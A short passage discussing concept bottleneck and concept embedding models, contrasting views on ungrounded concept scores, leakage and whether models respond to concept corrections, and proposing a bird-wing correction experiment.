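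Saralajew and colleagues argue that ungrounded scores undermine corrections, but they did not correct any concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga regards a model's response to corrections as the practical test of whether it uses its concepts or merely displays them beside the label. The concept embedding model might do well on this test despite its bypass gap, because its training included random corrections. Saralajew and colleagues allow for this, accepting that some leakage can be harmless when the concept list is incomplete. They ask only that researchers identify the source of any extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts.

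An informative experiment would correct wing concepts on birds whose wings are not the usual colour for their species. For these birds, a wing score inferred from the head would conflict with a correction based on the wing, and the predicted label would show whether the correction helped or misled the model.
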